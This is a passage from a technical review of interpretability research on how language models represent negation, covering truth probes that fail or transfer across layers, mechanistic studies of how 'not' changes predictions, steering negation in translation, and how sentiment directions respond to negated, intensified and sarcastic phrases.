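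Pairing the statements differently would have changed the outcome. "Paris is in France" is at t_G + t_P and "Paris is not in France" is at −t_G + t_P, so subtracting a statement's negation from it cancels t_P and leaves a multiple of t_G, plus any constant shift from "not". The CCS loss has a similar effect on such pairs. It is lower when a probe gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, which a linear probe can do only by ignoring t_P. That may be why CCS did well when Marks and Tegmark trained it on cities and neg_cities, but it doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann had so little success with a similar design.

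### The balance changes from layer to layer

If the lengths of t_G and t_P decide the outcome, it matters which layer they are measured in. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city sentences at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. It then rose, and in the middle layers, probes trained this way worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

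Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along t_G and along t_P. For balanced data, the term τ·t_G adds |t_G|² to the variance, so if the two directions are perpendicular, these shares can stand in for the squared lengths of t_G and t_P. The calculation below puts the shares into the derivation. It is only an illustration, and they do not make it themselves.

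| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Gap on affirmative statements (sum) | Gap on negated statements (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0.66 | 0 |

By layer 16, t_G has the larger share and t_P's share is shrinking, so the gap on negated statements becomes positive. The probe should rank false negated statements above true ones at layer 7, be near chance somewhere around layer 12, and rank them correctly after that. This roughly matches how the measured AUROC changes across layers. The gap at layer 7 is smaller on negated statements than on affirmative ones, but the AUROC can still be close to 0 if the gap is large compared with the scatter of the scores, because AUROC depends only on their order. The match can't be exact, since Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which need not point along t_G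 + t_P.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 12, a setting close to the one Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects "a stage of transition in the model's processing" and not a universal property of truth directions. The usual way of choosing a layer may have helped hide this. Researchers often choose the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the scatter within each class. In a dataset with only one polarity, t_P contributes as much to that distance as t_G does, so a layer can score well while t_P is still strong. Poulis and colleagues also found that the measure peaks at different layers for different tasks.

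Their evidence for a transition is good, but their description of the early layers needs a correction. They say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. But every sentence in the affirmative dataset has the same polarity, so a probe that captured only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 there. These probes were nearly perfect, so they must have been tracking something that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy". That could be the truth of the content or a close association between the places. If so, the early layers encode a fairly good answer to whether Paris goes with France, and the effect of "not" on that answer becomes prominent only later.

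The pattern across layers also agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions rotated from nearly opposite in early layers to aligned in later ones.

### Do larger models have a more consistent truth direction?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negation to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. They used four kinds of probe, including logistic regression, difference of means and a small neural network. The table shows how many topics the probes transferred on.

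| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. AUROCs on sentences about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, which rules out the idea that the probes create a truth direction by themselves.

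But they counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, so a probe that ranks a true negated statement above a false one 51% of the time would pass, even though it would be useless in practice. In terms of the derivation, an AUROC above 0.5 shows only that t_G is longer than t_P for that topic at that layer. The table therefore shows how often the probe avoided inversion, but doesn't measure how often it became reliable.

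A model can have a consistent truth direction even when a probe fails to transfer. Vicidomini's affirmative direction failed badly on negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet t_G classified the same kind of statement well in the same model. The model encoded the information, but affirmative training data could not isolate it, so the failure was at least partly due to how the probe was trained. Changing the type of probe doesn't help because affirmative statements alone give neither a linear probe nor a neural network a basis for choosing t_G over t_P.

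The choice of layer makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 for the smaller ones and layer 33 for the 70B models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched at layer 12, so four topics out of six is about what one would expect from a probe midway through the transition. A few layers later, the result could have been six. Poulis and colleagues report strong transfer between affirmative and negated city sentences in all four of their models, the smallest of which was Gemma-2-2B. They tested only one topic, but probes can evidently transfer across negation even in a model with 2 billion parameters if they read a suitable layer. For Llama-2-7B, the choice of layer may not be the main problem, because Bao and colleagues found little separation between true and false statements at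 any layer, except for Spanish translations.

Model size seems to matter in one comparison within a single model family. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Marks and Tegmark's published results for probes trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". Accuracy was 0.07 with LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 with LLaMA-2-70B. The paper's baseline, a classifier trained only on the wording of the sentences, scored 0.00. The 13B probe therefore labelled nearly every sentence wrongly, much like the baseline, while the 70B probe performed close to chance. "Smaller" is the opposite of "larger", not its negation, but the problem has the same form because the feature "x is the larger number" correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other.

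### Two may not be the final number

The evidence so far covers only one operator and short factual sentences. Vicidomini's results suggest that even for affirmative statements, a single direction captures only part of what a model represents. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, one direction reached an AUROC of 0.938, and logistic regression on the full activations reached 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap to the variety of the material, because the truth direction differs somewhat between categories of fact and logistic regression can combine several directions instead of using one for every category.

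The wording around a statement also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before their sentences and "Answer:" after them, then trained new probes. The new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in some layers for simple sentences about cities, negations of those sentences, and conjunctions of two facts. Probes trained on the bare sentences lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at particular layers, for both affirmative and negated sentences. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

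*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that truth directions range from fully general to specific to one domain, with partly shared directions in between. If that is right, t_G is general across affirmative and negated statements, since its training data contained both, but how far it extends to other kinds of text has to be tested separately for each.

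## How does a language model work out what "not" does to a sentence?

A truth probe may give the wrong result for "Paris is not in Italy" because the probe uses the wrong direction, or because the model has not combined "not" with the rest of the sentence at that layer and token. Several studies from 2026 help distinguish these cases by tracing what "not" changes inside a model.

### Suppressing a concept or building its opposite

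*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about how a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animal words and then lowers the scores of those that name amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of words that fit, such as "dog".

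The researchers wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in whether they contained "not" (in the example, the affirmative version has "indeed" instead). For each pair, they compared the scores the model gave to two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog".

The six models had about 7 billion parameters each and had not been trained to follow instructions. They scored the right word higher on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, "not" shifted the scores in the right direction. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the scores have shifted in the right direction, but "frog", now the wrong word, still scores higher.

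Zhou and colleagues checked whether models with an accuracy near 50% on negated prompts were guessing. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Its accuracy on these prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so early in training the model seems to have systematically favoured the answer that would be right without "not".

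### The route from "not" to the next word

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention brings information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether the phrase was negated.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about the whole negated phrase to the last token, where the model chooses the next word. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy.
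3. MLPs in later layers, roughly 17 to 25, raise the scores of words that fit the negated phrase.

After the early step, "not" looks roughly like one vector added to the activations of every negated word. By the exclusive-or argument, adding the same vector everywhere cannot reverse anything by itself, so later layers have to combine it with the content to get the meaning of the phrase.

Zhou and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to convert attention's output in the middle layers directly into word scores. For "not gas", the attention output raised the score of "solid", and for "not located near the ocean", it raised the score of "inland". They then used another language model to check the ten highest-scoring words at each of nine layers. For over 80% of prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase. Among the lowest-scoring words, it found the excluded concept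 for over 30%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct and suppress, and that construction matters more. Their examples are convincing, but the percentages are a loose measure because one match among as many as 90 words was enough to count. Under the instructions, a match could be an opposite, an incompatible category or anything that strongly implied "not Y".

The components involved may also depend on the text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) identified a small set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that affect how GPT-2, an older and smaller model, handles negation. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's main test sentences but more sensitive on a second dataset.

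### What happened without late attention

If the model processes "not" correctly, something else must make "frog" more likely. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention heads in later layers that respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" whether or not the phrase is negated. To test this, they let each token, from a chosen layer onwards, attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no meaningful information.

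| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

The improvement shows that late attention causes some of the errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to it, but the table only partly supports this. Disabling late attention removed between 18% and 38% of the errors, and the model still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. These figures are also the best across all layers, picked using the same prompts, so they probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

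### A shared negation signal

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a larger and more varied set of questions. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to material from six existing benchmarks, producing 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the negated question.

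They tested eight models on about half of these pairs and counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. In 37% to 71% of these cases, the models gave the same answer to the negated question. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, so the problem is not confined to small open models. When the models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

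"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, so the repetition rate may overstate how often models fail to process negation. But models also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, which fits the internal measurements described below.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" affects the output mainly through other words. They studied Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers. They replaced the information that one group of tokens passed to another with that from the paired question, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. Replacing what "not" passed directly to the last token moved the preference by only 1.3% of the full difference. Replacing what it passed to the words "the capital of" moved the preference by 15.1%, with the peak at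 layers 8 to 11. Those words then affected the last token mainly at layers 22 to 25, where replacing what they passed to it moved the preference by 21.9%.

Negation changed the last token's activation in a similar way whatever the question was about. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between a single question's change and the mean change was 0.853. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the last token's activation in cases where the model had successfully changed its answer, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of them.

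This signal does not specify a new answer, because it is much the same for capitals, colours and occupations. Yoon and colleagues identify three changes that follow it:

- Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
- Certain neurons in the MLPs raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris.

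Within a category, the neurons tend to promote the same few answers, even when the original answer is different. This usually produces a reasonable alternative, but it fails when the answer they promote most is the one the question excludes.

### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find suppression and promotion, but they differ on what the model promotes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it promotes a meaning built from the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". According to Yoon and colleagues, the model promotes an answer it favours from the right category, without properly taking into account which answer it has to exclude.

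The questions may explain much of this. "Gas" appears in the prompt and has obvious alternatives, so the model can build something like "solid". "Madrid" does not appear in the question, and "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite. A model could construct an opposite where one exists and otherwise fall back on a favourite answer. Running both analyses on the same prompts would test this.

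Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to separate attention heads that override a working process, while Yoon and colleagues find that the process itself is too weak. In Gemma 3-12B, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model kept the same answer.

These descriptions could overlap, since a head that still draws on "Spain" also favours the wrong answer. But Yoon and colleagues' interventions suggest that attention is not the main problem in their model. In cases where the model always repeated its answer, removing what the selected heads took from "Spain" lowered the repetition rate only from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the changes that negation caused in the selected neurons lowered it to 58.6%.

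They then trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident in the original answer. On the five benchmarks not used for training, the model changed its answer in 85% of cases, up from 47%. The result fits their diagnosis, although standard fine-tuning increased the rate just as much by relying on a much smaller set of replacement answers.

### Adding and removing "not" by steering

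In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested whether a single direction could control negation in another task, translation. They wrote pairs of short sentences, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store", in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they found the direction by subtracting the average activation of the affirmative sentences from that of the negated ones. They then added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model translated a sentence.

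Adding the direction inserted a negation in 60% to 99% of translations, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it removed the negation in 75% to 100% of translations. A translation counted as a success only if it stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content. Random directions of the same length almost never inserted a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

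The directions also worked across languages. The English direction inserted negations in 48% to 100% of cases and removed them in 77% to 99%. Directions from different languages had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82, so they were related but not identical.

The effect extended beyond words like "not". Some models translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction could turn this into "want". Doing so reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 such cases.

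Nguyen and colleagues also found individual features that could control negation. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in Gemma 3-4B responded mainly to negation words, while one in Llama-3.1-8B responded to other words in negated sentences. How well a probe detects negation could therefore depend on which word it is applied to, even when the model handles the sentence correctly.

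### Why "this is negated" differs from "this is true"

A direction that controls negation this well might seem suitable for detecting truth, but the two-direction account shows why it isn't. Let n be the constant shift that "not" adds to an activation. Leaving out the overall average, the four Paris statements sit at these points:

| Affirmative | Negated | Negated minus affirmative |
|---|---|---|
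| Paris is in France: t_G + t_P | Paris is not in France: −t_G + t_P + n | n − 2t_G |
| Paris is in Italy: −t_G − t_P | Paris is not in Italy: t_G − t_P + n | n + 2t_G |

Averaging the two differences leaves n. The truth direction t_G cancels because "not" makes one statement false and the other true. A probe along n could therefore detect negation perfectly and still have an AUROC of 0.5 for truth. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, nothing determines whether "She is at the store" is true, so there is little reason to expect a truth component to remain after averaging.

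Steering along n would make "Paris is in France" false and "Paris is in Italy" true. The same added vector affects truth differently depending on the content, so later layers have to combine the vector with the content. Successful steering shows that the model uses information about polarity, but not that n encodes whether the resulting sentence is true.

The same applies to Yoon and colleagues' negation signal, also obtained by averaging the differences between negated and affirmative prompts. Finding this signal at a token shows that information about "not" has reached that token, but the model may not have finished working out what the sentence means.

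### A model's answer is also a readout

Even if a model has computed whether a negated statement is true, its answer may not use the result. When the model chooses between two words such as "True" and "False", its choice depends on the difference between their scores. As *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) points out, this difference is a projection of the final activation onto a fixed direction. The model's answer therefore works like a linear probe with a cut-off at zero.

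The direction can fail in two ways. It may rank the statements correctly but put every score on the same side of the cut-off, so the model always gives the same answer. Or it may miss information that another direction would pick up. In one of the paper's experiments, a model answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials and was wrong on half of them, while a probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.964.

A probe that is more accurate than the model may be doing some of the computation itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for sums, where probes recovered the right answer with over 90% accuracy. The probes might have learned to do the arithmetic from the numbers in the question, although the paper's preferred explanation is that they refined partial information about the result. For negation, the exclusive-or argument guards against this problem, because if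 one linear probe works on both affirmative and negated statements, the model must have already combined the "not" with the rest of the statement.

### Perfect probes and reversed answers

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers on 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The models answered "True" or "False", and the probes read the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. Laubrock studied six models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

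The clearest results come from OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model. The table shows results for both models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The AUROCs in the table are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores.

| AUROC on negated statements | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
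|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Before fine-tuning, both models answered "False" almost every time. But a poor cut-off cannot explain Apertus's AUROC of 0.27, which means it tended to give more support to "True" when the statement was false than when it was true. Fine-tuning corrected the answers of both models. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already ranked the negated statements perfectly without it.

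Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined each fact with the negation but that their answers didn't reflect it. The probes' perfect performance doesn't establish that the models combined the two. The probes were trained and tested only on negated statements, so they could have detected whether the city is in the country and reversed the sign.

The probes trained on affirmative statements are more informative. They ranked negated statements in the wrong order before fine-tuning and in the right order afterwards. The wrong order suggests that t_P was stronger than t_G at that layer and token. Apertus may therefore have given reversed answers because it had mostly computed whether the city and country belong together and had made little use of the "not". Laubrock likewise suspects that the base models' answers followed this association, but did not test it statement by statement.

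To find where fine-tuning repairs the answers, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at selected tokens. At layer 16 of 32, copying activations only at the tokens after the statement ("Answer with one word (True or False). Answer:") was enough to repair the answers completely. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and from 0.27 to 1.00 in Apertus.

The two models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. The figure was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so the transfer did not depend on the question coming first. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements, as well as how it uses them in an answer. In Apertus, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement appeared in the tokens that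 followed.

### Which layer and token to probe

These experiments suggest that models combine "not" with the content it negates in the middle layers. Information about the negated phrase reaches the last token around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 22 to 25 of 48 in Gemma 3-12B. The repair in OLMo 2 becomes visible between layers 10 and 16 of 32. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G also catches up with t_P at about this depth. A probe at layer 4 may detect both the content and the "not" before the model has combined them. Researchers still have to find the right layer to probe for each model and type of prompt, because most of these experiments studied how models choose an answer, not how they judge a statement.

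Later layers bring a different risk, because activations at the last token increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu saw a similar pattern in a deception game, where truth probes fitted on cooperative contexts read the true value in the middle layers, and their readings inverted only in later layers. Probing only the final layers can therefore miss cases where the model has worked out the truth of a statement but answers wrongly.

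Most truth studies probe the last token of the statement, which is still a sensible place to start. But the difference between a right and a wrong answer can arise mainly at later tokens, as it does in Apertus, so researchers should also probe the tokens of any question or instruction that follows the statement.

Comparing a probe with the model's answers then helps to locate a failure, provided that the probe's training data contain affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers:

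| Probe on negated statements | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The model has combined "not" with the content, but its answer does not use the result. |
| Wrong | Correct | The probe is at the wrong layer or token, or the information is not linear there. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model may not have combined them, but a probe at another layer or token could still succeed. |

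Laubrock's results do not show which row fits the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, because one probe was trained only on negated statements and the other only on affirmative ones. Training a single probe on both would help settle the question.

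## Does a sentiment direction reverse when praise or blame is negated?

Negating a word changes its sentiment but does not always produce the opposite. "Not terrible", for example, is much weaker praise than "excellent". A sentiment probe whose score reversed exactly under negation would therefore be wrong about many phrases, so evaluating a sentiment probe on negation requires knowing how people understand negated words.

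### How far "not" moves a word

For *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected ratings for 3,207 words and phrases. Annotators saw four at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, from −1 to 1, is the fraction of times they picked it as most positive minus the fraction of times they picked it as most negative. People could notice a difference of about 0.07.

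They used the ratings to test two rules that older sentiment software relied on. Under the reversing hypothesis, negation changes a word's score from s to −s. Under the shifting hypothesis, negation subtracts a fixed amount b from a positive score and adds b to a negative one.

On average, negation lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Strong words moved further than weak ones, so the shift isn't fixed, but they moved much less than a full reversal would require. Reversing "severe", which scores −0.833, would take a shift of 1.67, about twice the average for negative words.

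The same negator can also affect similar words very differently. The table compares people's ratings of three phrases with the two rules' predictions, where b is set to the average shift of 0.926.

| Word | Score | Prediction if reversed | Prediction if shifted | Rating with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.370 | −0.542 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.328 | −0.112 |
| better | 0.486 | −0.486 | −0.440 | 0.666 |

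"Never good" almost exactly reverses "good", "never easy" is only slightly negative, and "never better" is more positive than "better", presumably because people say it when things are going very well. Using the average shift for "never" alone, 0.650, misses these differences because it puts all three phrases slightly below zero.

Despite these exceptions, negation usually reverses the order of a positive and a negative word. With average shifts, negation would move "good" to −0.37 and "severe" to −0.04. The negated "severe" would then be more positive than the negated "good", but the gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.33. As with truth, adding a fixed "not" vector can't reverse the order, so the model has to combine the "not" with the word.

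AUROC measures only whether a probe gets this order right. Checking whether the scores moved by the right amount requires comparing them with human ratings.

### A sentiment direction learned from adjectives

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of a sentiment direction under negation in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models that are small by current standards. Their prompts followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled with either two positive words or two negative ones, and they recorded the activation at the adjective.

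The researchers found the sentiment direction with five methods. Two of them, logistic regression and the difference between the average positive and negative activations, use labels. Two others work without labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which they vary most. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), searches for the direction that most changes the model's next word when researchers swap the activations' values along it between a positive and a negative prompt. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

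The directions also affected the models' output. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping the value along the DAS direction reversed the model's judgement for 53.5% of paired phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film reviews. Directions found by the other methods reversed 12% to 17%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%.

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples of negation and measured the score at the negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. They counted a score as reversed if it crossed the average. A reversal of 100% presumably means that the score ended as far on one side of the average as it had started on the other.

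| Method | Scores reversed | Median size of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference between averages | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

Most scores reversed, whichever method produced the direction. But this is very little evidence, because it comes from only 27 examples in one 12-layer model, with one word scored per example. A single example changes the percentage of reversals by almost four points. The estimated size of the reversal more than doubles from one method to another, so we can't determine from these results whether GPT-2 weakens negated words as people do. Tigges and colleagues also give no figures for the same words in affirmative sentences. If the score for "fail" also rose between layers 1 and 10 in "You always fail", negation could not explain all of the rise in the negated sentence.

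### "You never fail. Don't doubt it."

Tigges and colleagues also plotted the score of every word in this text at every layer of GPT-2 small. In the first couple of layers, "fail" and "doubt" had negative scores, as they would on their own. A few layers later, both were positive. The pattern was much the same when the model read each sentence separately, so the change in the score for "doubt" did not depend on the sentence before it.

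The reversal can happen at the negated word itself because "never" and "Don't" come before it. This fits the early step that Zhou and colleagues found in larger models, in which attention carries information from "not" to the word it negates.

Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons in GPT-2 small whose output lies along the sentiment direction, and found some that respond to negated words. One in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, and they traced part of its input to an attention head in layer 1. That head attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if it is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". A neuron in layer 5 responds to negative words that follow contractions such as "didn't". They call these examples anecdotal, and they did not work out the full mechanism.

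The sentiment direction came only from affirmative sentences, but in later layers it also followed the meaning of negated ones, as truth probes trained on affirmative statements often do.

### Sentiment collects at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues found that models also gather sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Several important attention heads drew mainly on the comma after "John hates parties" and passed the information to the later "John" and to "feels", where other heads used it to predict the next word.

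To measure how much the commas mattered, the researchers swapped in information from a story with the opposite preferences. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead.

| Information swapped | Drop in the model's preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| The phrases and their commas | 75% |
| The phrases only | 38% |
| The commas only | 37% |

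The punctuation mattered more when the opinion was further back in the text. In a version with full stops, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. Adding 22 tokens of irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, raised the ratio to 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar result with real film reviews, using ones that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large.

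A probe for the sentiment of a clause should therefore read the punctuation mark that ends it, as truth probes often do. A middle layer is a good starting point, because the directions from the film template transferred best to real reviews there. Averaging over all tokens is riskier for negated text, since the average includes words before the "not", such as "The film was". But the stories used "loves" and "hates" without negation, so these experiments don't show whether the comma after "John doesn't love parties" carries the reversed sentiment.

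The best layer may also differ between praise and blame. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) traced negative outcomes to early layers of several open models and positive outcomes to middle and late layers.

In a chat, the position also determines whose sentiment the probe measures. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared emotion scores at two positions in conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: the punctuation at the end of the user's message and the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). Scores at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply better (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

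### Negated feelings in a larger model

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested negation in a much more capable model than GPT-2. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "happy" or "desperate". The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions, after removing patterns that also occur in neutral text.

They then compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word, both versions had similar positive scores in early layers. By late layers, the score was close to zero for the negated version but still strongly positive for the affirmative one. At the colon before Claude's reply, the two versions differed only in later layers.

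The scores fell to zero instead of reversing, but this doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result. Tigges and colleagues used an axis with praise at one end and blame at the other, while each of these vectors represents a single emotion. Someone who is not sad isn't necessarily happy, so a score near zero on the "sad" vector makes sense.

### Intensifiers, "but" and sarcasm

It is natural to model intensifiers as multipliers. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) traces the idea to a 1959 survey by Cliff, in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" multiplied an adjective's strength by a stable amount. On this model, "very" should make "good" more positive and "bad" more negative, and adding one fixed vector for "very" could not do both.

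Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings are less regular. "Certainly" made "important" more positive by 0.21 but "hope" less positive by 0.31. For more than a third of phrases with adverbs like "certainly", the change was too small for people to notice. But "less" lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.835, almost as much as a negation did.

Sofroniew and colleagues report a related result from varying numbers instead of adverbs. The "terrified" vector scored higher in late layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg. The activations can therefore reflect intensity that depends on context.

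There is little evidence on how probes handle "but". Tigges and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 small that responds to "but" after "not bad", and another that responds to "however" after something negative. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude on 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion "but" another person feels a different one. When the text later referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in later layers. This shows that Claude tracks which person feels which emotion. The experiment didn't test sentences such as "The acting was good but the film was dull", where a probe has to combine two opinions about the same thing.

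The most direct test of sarcasm comes from a robotics paper. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, controlled a robot's face with a sentiment score read from a language model's final layer. They wrote 200 sets of three texts, each with a sentence of context followed by a quotation:

- Sarcastic: bad circumstances, then a positive remark.
- Sincere: good circumstances, then the same positive remark.
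- Literal: bad circumstances, then a negative remark.

Qwen2.5-0.5B's score at the end of the text was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was 0.20 in Llama-3.2-3B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the situation and not just the words.

That is right, but it doesn't show that the models detected sarcasm, because the context differs as well as the speaker's intention. Carrying the mood of the context forward would produce the same result. Sofroniew and colleagues observed this carry-over without sarcasm. After a user said that their marriage had been going badly, the "happy" score stayed lower in late layers for an identical sentence about an anniversary party.

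The literal version's scores were within 0.15 of the sarcastic version's in 81.5% of sets, which could mean either that the models represented the sarcastic remark as negative or that the remark hardly affected the score. A fourth version, with bad circumstances followed by sincere praise, would help distinguish these explanations. For example, a patient could describe a painful operation and then thank the nurses.

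### How sentiment differs from truth

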